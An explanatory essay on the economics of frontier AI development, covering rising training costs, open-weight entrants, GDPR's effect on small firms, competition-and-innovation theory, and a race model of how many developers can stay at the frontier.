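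The cost of training rose 3.5-fold a year between 2023 and 2026, or more than fortyfold in total. The number of developers at the frontier still increased, because several rich companies entered or caught up. Rising costs seem to have pushed out startups just behind the frontier, but none of its leaders so far. Having fewer developers would not necessarily weaken competition. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can rise simply because efficient companies win customers.

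### Newcomers and open models

A rich newcomer can still reach the frontier. xAI had one of the three leading models 17 months after Musk founded it. Korinek and Vipra take this as evidence that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough.

Renting chips lowers a developer's initial cost because it does not have to build a data center. Reflection AI, a startup that develops open models, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for Nvidia chips from July 2026, according to Clubic's *SpaceX : l’IA « Colossus » au cœur d’un data center géant* (2026). The contract is worth up to $6.3 billion over three and a half years. But Reflection's rent of $450 million a quarter is only about a twentieth of what Anthropic paid for compute in the third quarter.

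Other companies are competing by releasing open-weight models. The French developer Mistral released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October 2026, according to The Next Web. Amazon released Ergo on December 1. Ergo passed 65 percent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, but cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests.

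Ergo and Large 4 are probably at least as far behind the closed frontier as the best open models, which trail it by about four months, though a 20-point difference on one test can't be converted into a number of months.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that each extra dollar spent on training buys less of an advantage over open models. It cites DeepSeek-R1, which matched an OpenAI reasoning model at a reported training cost of under $6 million. But such figures usually leave out the cost of experiments. Mertens and colleagues also found that better methods made a much larger difference below the frontier than at it. The compute needed for a modest score on one benchmark fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included.

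These results are consistent if higher costs keep companies from reaching the frontier but still allow them to follow behind it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of national AI programs, similarly concludes that a determined country can always match the previous year's frontier models.

### What European privacy law did to small companies

The compliance costs of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, have been well studied. Companies that handle personal data must have a legal basis for using it, keep records and answer users' requests. Much of this work costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, although the largest fines rise with sales.

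*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, that more than 27,000 websites used. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers. Concentration among the suppliers, measured as the sum of their squared market shares, had risen by 17 percent. Google and Facebook gained share, perhaps because websites considered large suppliers safer. Across all suppliers, both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but they persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

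Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) found a larger effect on phone apps in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

The results suggest that a compliance cost can reduce entry well before it becomes a serious burden for the largest companies. They are weaker evidence about how many developers would remain at the AI frontier, because one person can write an app, and paperwork that makes an app not worth keeping would add little to OpenAI's costs. A similar law for AI would mostly affect smaller developers and companies that build products on other developers' models.

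Korinek and Vipra point out that privacy rules can also help large companies by restricting the transfer of data between companies. The GDPR's restrictions may favor companies that already have the most data and give others a reason to merge with them.

### Would fewer developers make slower progress?

Competition gives developers a reason to hurry. OpenAI released seven updates to GPT-4 in under 20 months, several of them shortly after a competitor took first place in user rankings. Competing developers also try different ideas, so one developer's wrong choice slows overall progress less. With fewer developers, a promising method could go untested for longer.

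On the other hand, rivals waste compute by repeating each other's experiments. Duplication has probably increased since 2022, because developers now publish less about their methods. If five equal developers merged into three without losing any chips, each would have 67 percent more compute. If compute was growing fivefold a year, that would put their training runs about four months ahead. The gain would occur only once, and some of the chips might be used to serve customers instead of training models. Anthropic, for example, used its new capacity at Colossus 1 to raise usage limits.

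In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom, Blundell and colleagues (2005) offer a reason why both arguments can be right. They compare companies level with their rivals and companies that have fallen behind. More competition reduces the profits of companies that are level, so they innovate to get ahead. It also reduces what companies that are behind can earn by catching up, so they may stop trying. Innovation should therefore rise with competition at first and then fall.

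"Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship" (Aghion et al., 2005) examined 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. It treated lower profit margins as a sign of more competition and measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. It used changes in British and European competition policy to help separate cause from effect. Innovation was highest at a middling level of competition. Hashmi (2013) repeated the exercise with US manufacturers and found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation, so the pattern may not hold everywhere.

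The leading AI developers are closely matched, which in this theory means that competition strongly encourages innovation. But OpenAI's losses are so large that its profit margin is far outside the ordinary range, and at the most competitive end of the British data, less competition was associated with more innovation. The theory therefore does not settle whether losing one of five AI developers would slow progress.

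In the race model of Jensen and colleagues, with safety again left out, n identical developers compete for a prize of fixed value, and each spends a fraction β(n − 1)/n² of that value on compute. The table uses a β of 0.5.

| Developers | Compute spending by each, share of prize | Total compute spending | Profit of each before fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
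| 4 | 9.4% | 37.5% | 15.6% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 40% | 12.0% |

If the prize is worth $100 billion, four developers can afford a fixed cost of $14 billion each, but five cannot. When one of the five leaves, each of the others spends 17 percent more on compute, but total compute spending falls by 6 percent. If two leave instead of one, each of the remaining three spends 39 percent more and the total falls by 17 percent.

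Whether that speeds up progress depends on how easily discoveries spread. If developers keep their methods secret, each learns only from its own experiments, so having more compute per developer helps. If methods spread quickly, every developer benefits from experiments across the industry, so losing one hurts more.

The model breaks down when only one developer is left, because it could win the prize while spending almost nothing. A real monopolist would still want a better product to sell, but it would have less reason to rush. Even two or three developers might limit their research spending. *Underinvestment and Market Structure* shows that companies can keep this spending low if each expects the others to retaliate against an increase by spending more themselves. The arrangement fails when discoveries spread easily between companies. In AI, distillation and staff changing employers make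 such spread likely, although growing secrecy makes it harder.

Competition can also make development faster but less safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that can improve their chance of finishing first by taking fewer precautions. In the model, adding teams can increase the risk of disaster, especially when finishing first depends more on taking risks than on skill.

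Korinek and Vipra describe a case in which progress could become both faster and more concentrated. A developer with better internal models can use them to build the next generation sooner, so its lead may grow until nobody can catch up. If AI does much of the research, a cost increase that slows only the leader's competitors could make that lead permanent.

### When the leader changes but the frontier does not slow

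In the race model with two developers, if the price of compute rises by 50 percent for the leader alone, the leader buys 34 percent less compute and falls about three months behind where it would have been. If its rival was one month behind, the rival takes the lead, and the frontier is delayed by about one month instead of three. When chips are scarce, the rival can also buy the chips the former leader gives up, which could make up for some of that month.

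The damage from losing the leading developer is therefore limited by the size of its lead over the second. That lead was much larger in 2023, when GPT-4 had no close competitor. Anthropic first took the top place in user rankings in March 2024, a year after GPT-4 came out. A legal or financial blow that stopped OpenAI in 2023 could have delayed the frontier by many months.

Fixed costs are the most likely to change who competes without slowing the frontier, if at least two strong developers remain and someone else uses the departing company's chips. If a lawsuit closed Reflection AI, SpaceX could rent the same chips to another developer. But if a court order shut down a data center, nobody could use its chips until the order ended.

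A price increase for all developers would leave the same company in the lead, but it would also slow every rival, so none could make up for the leader's delay.
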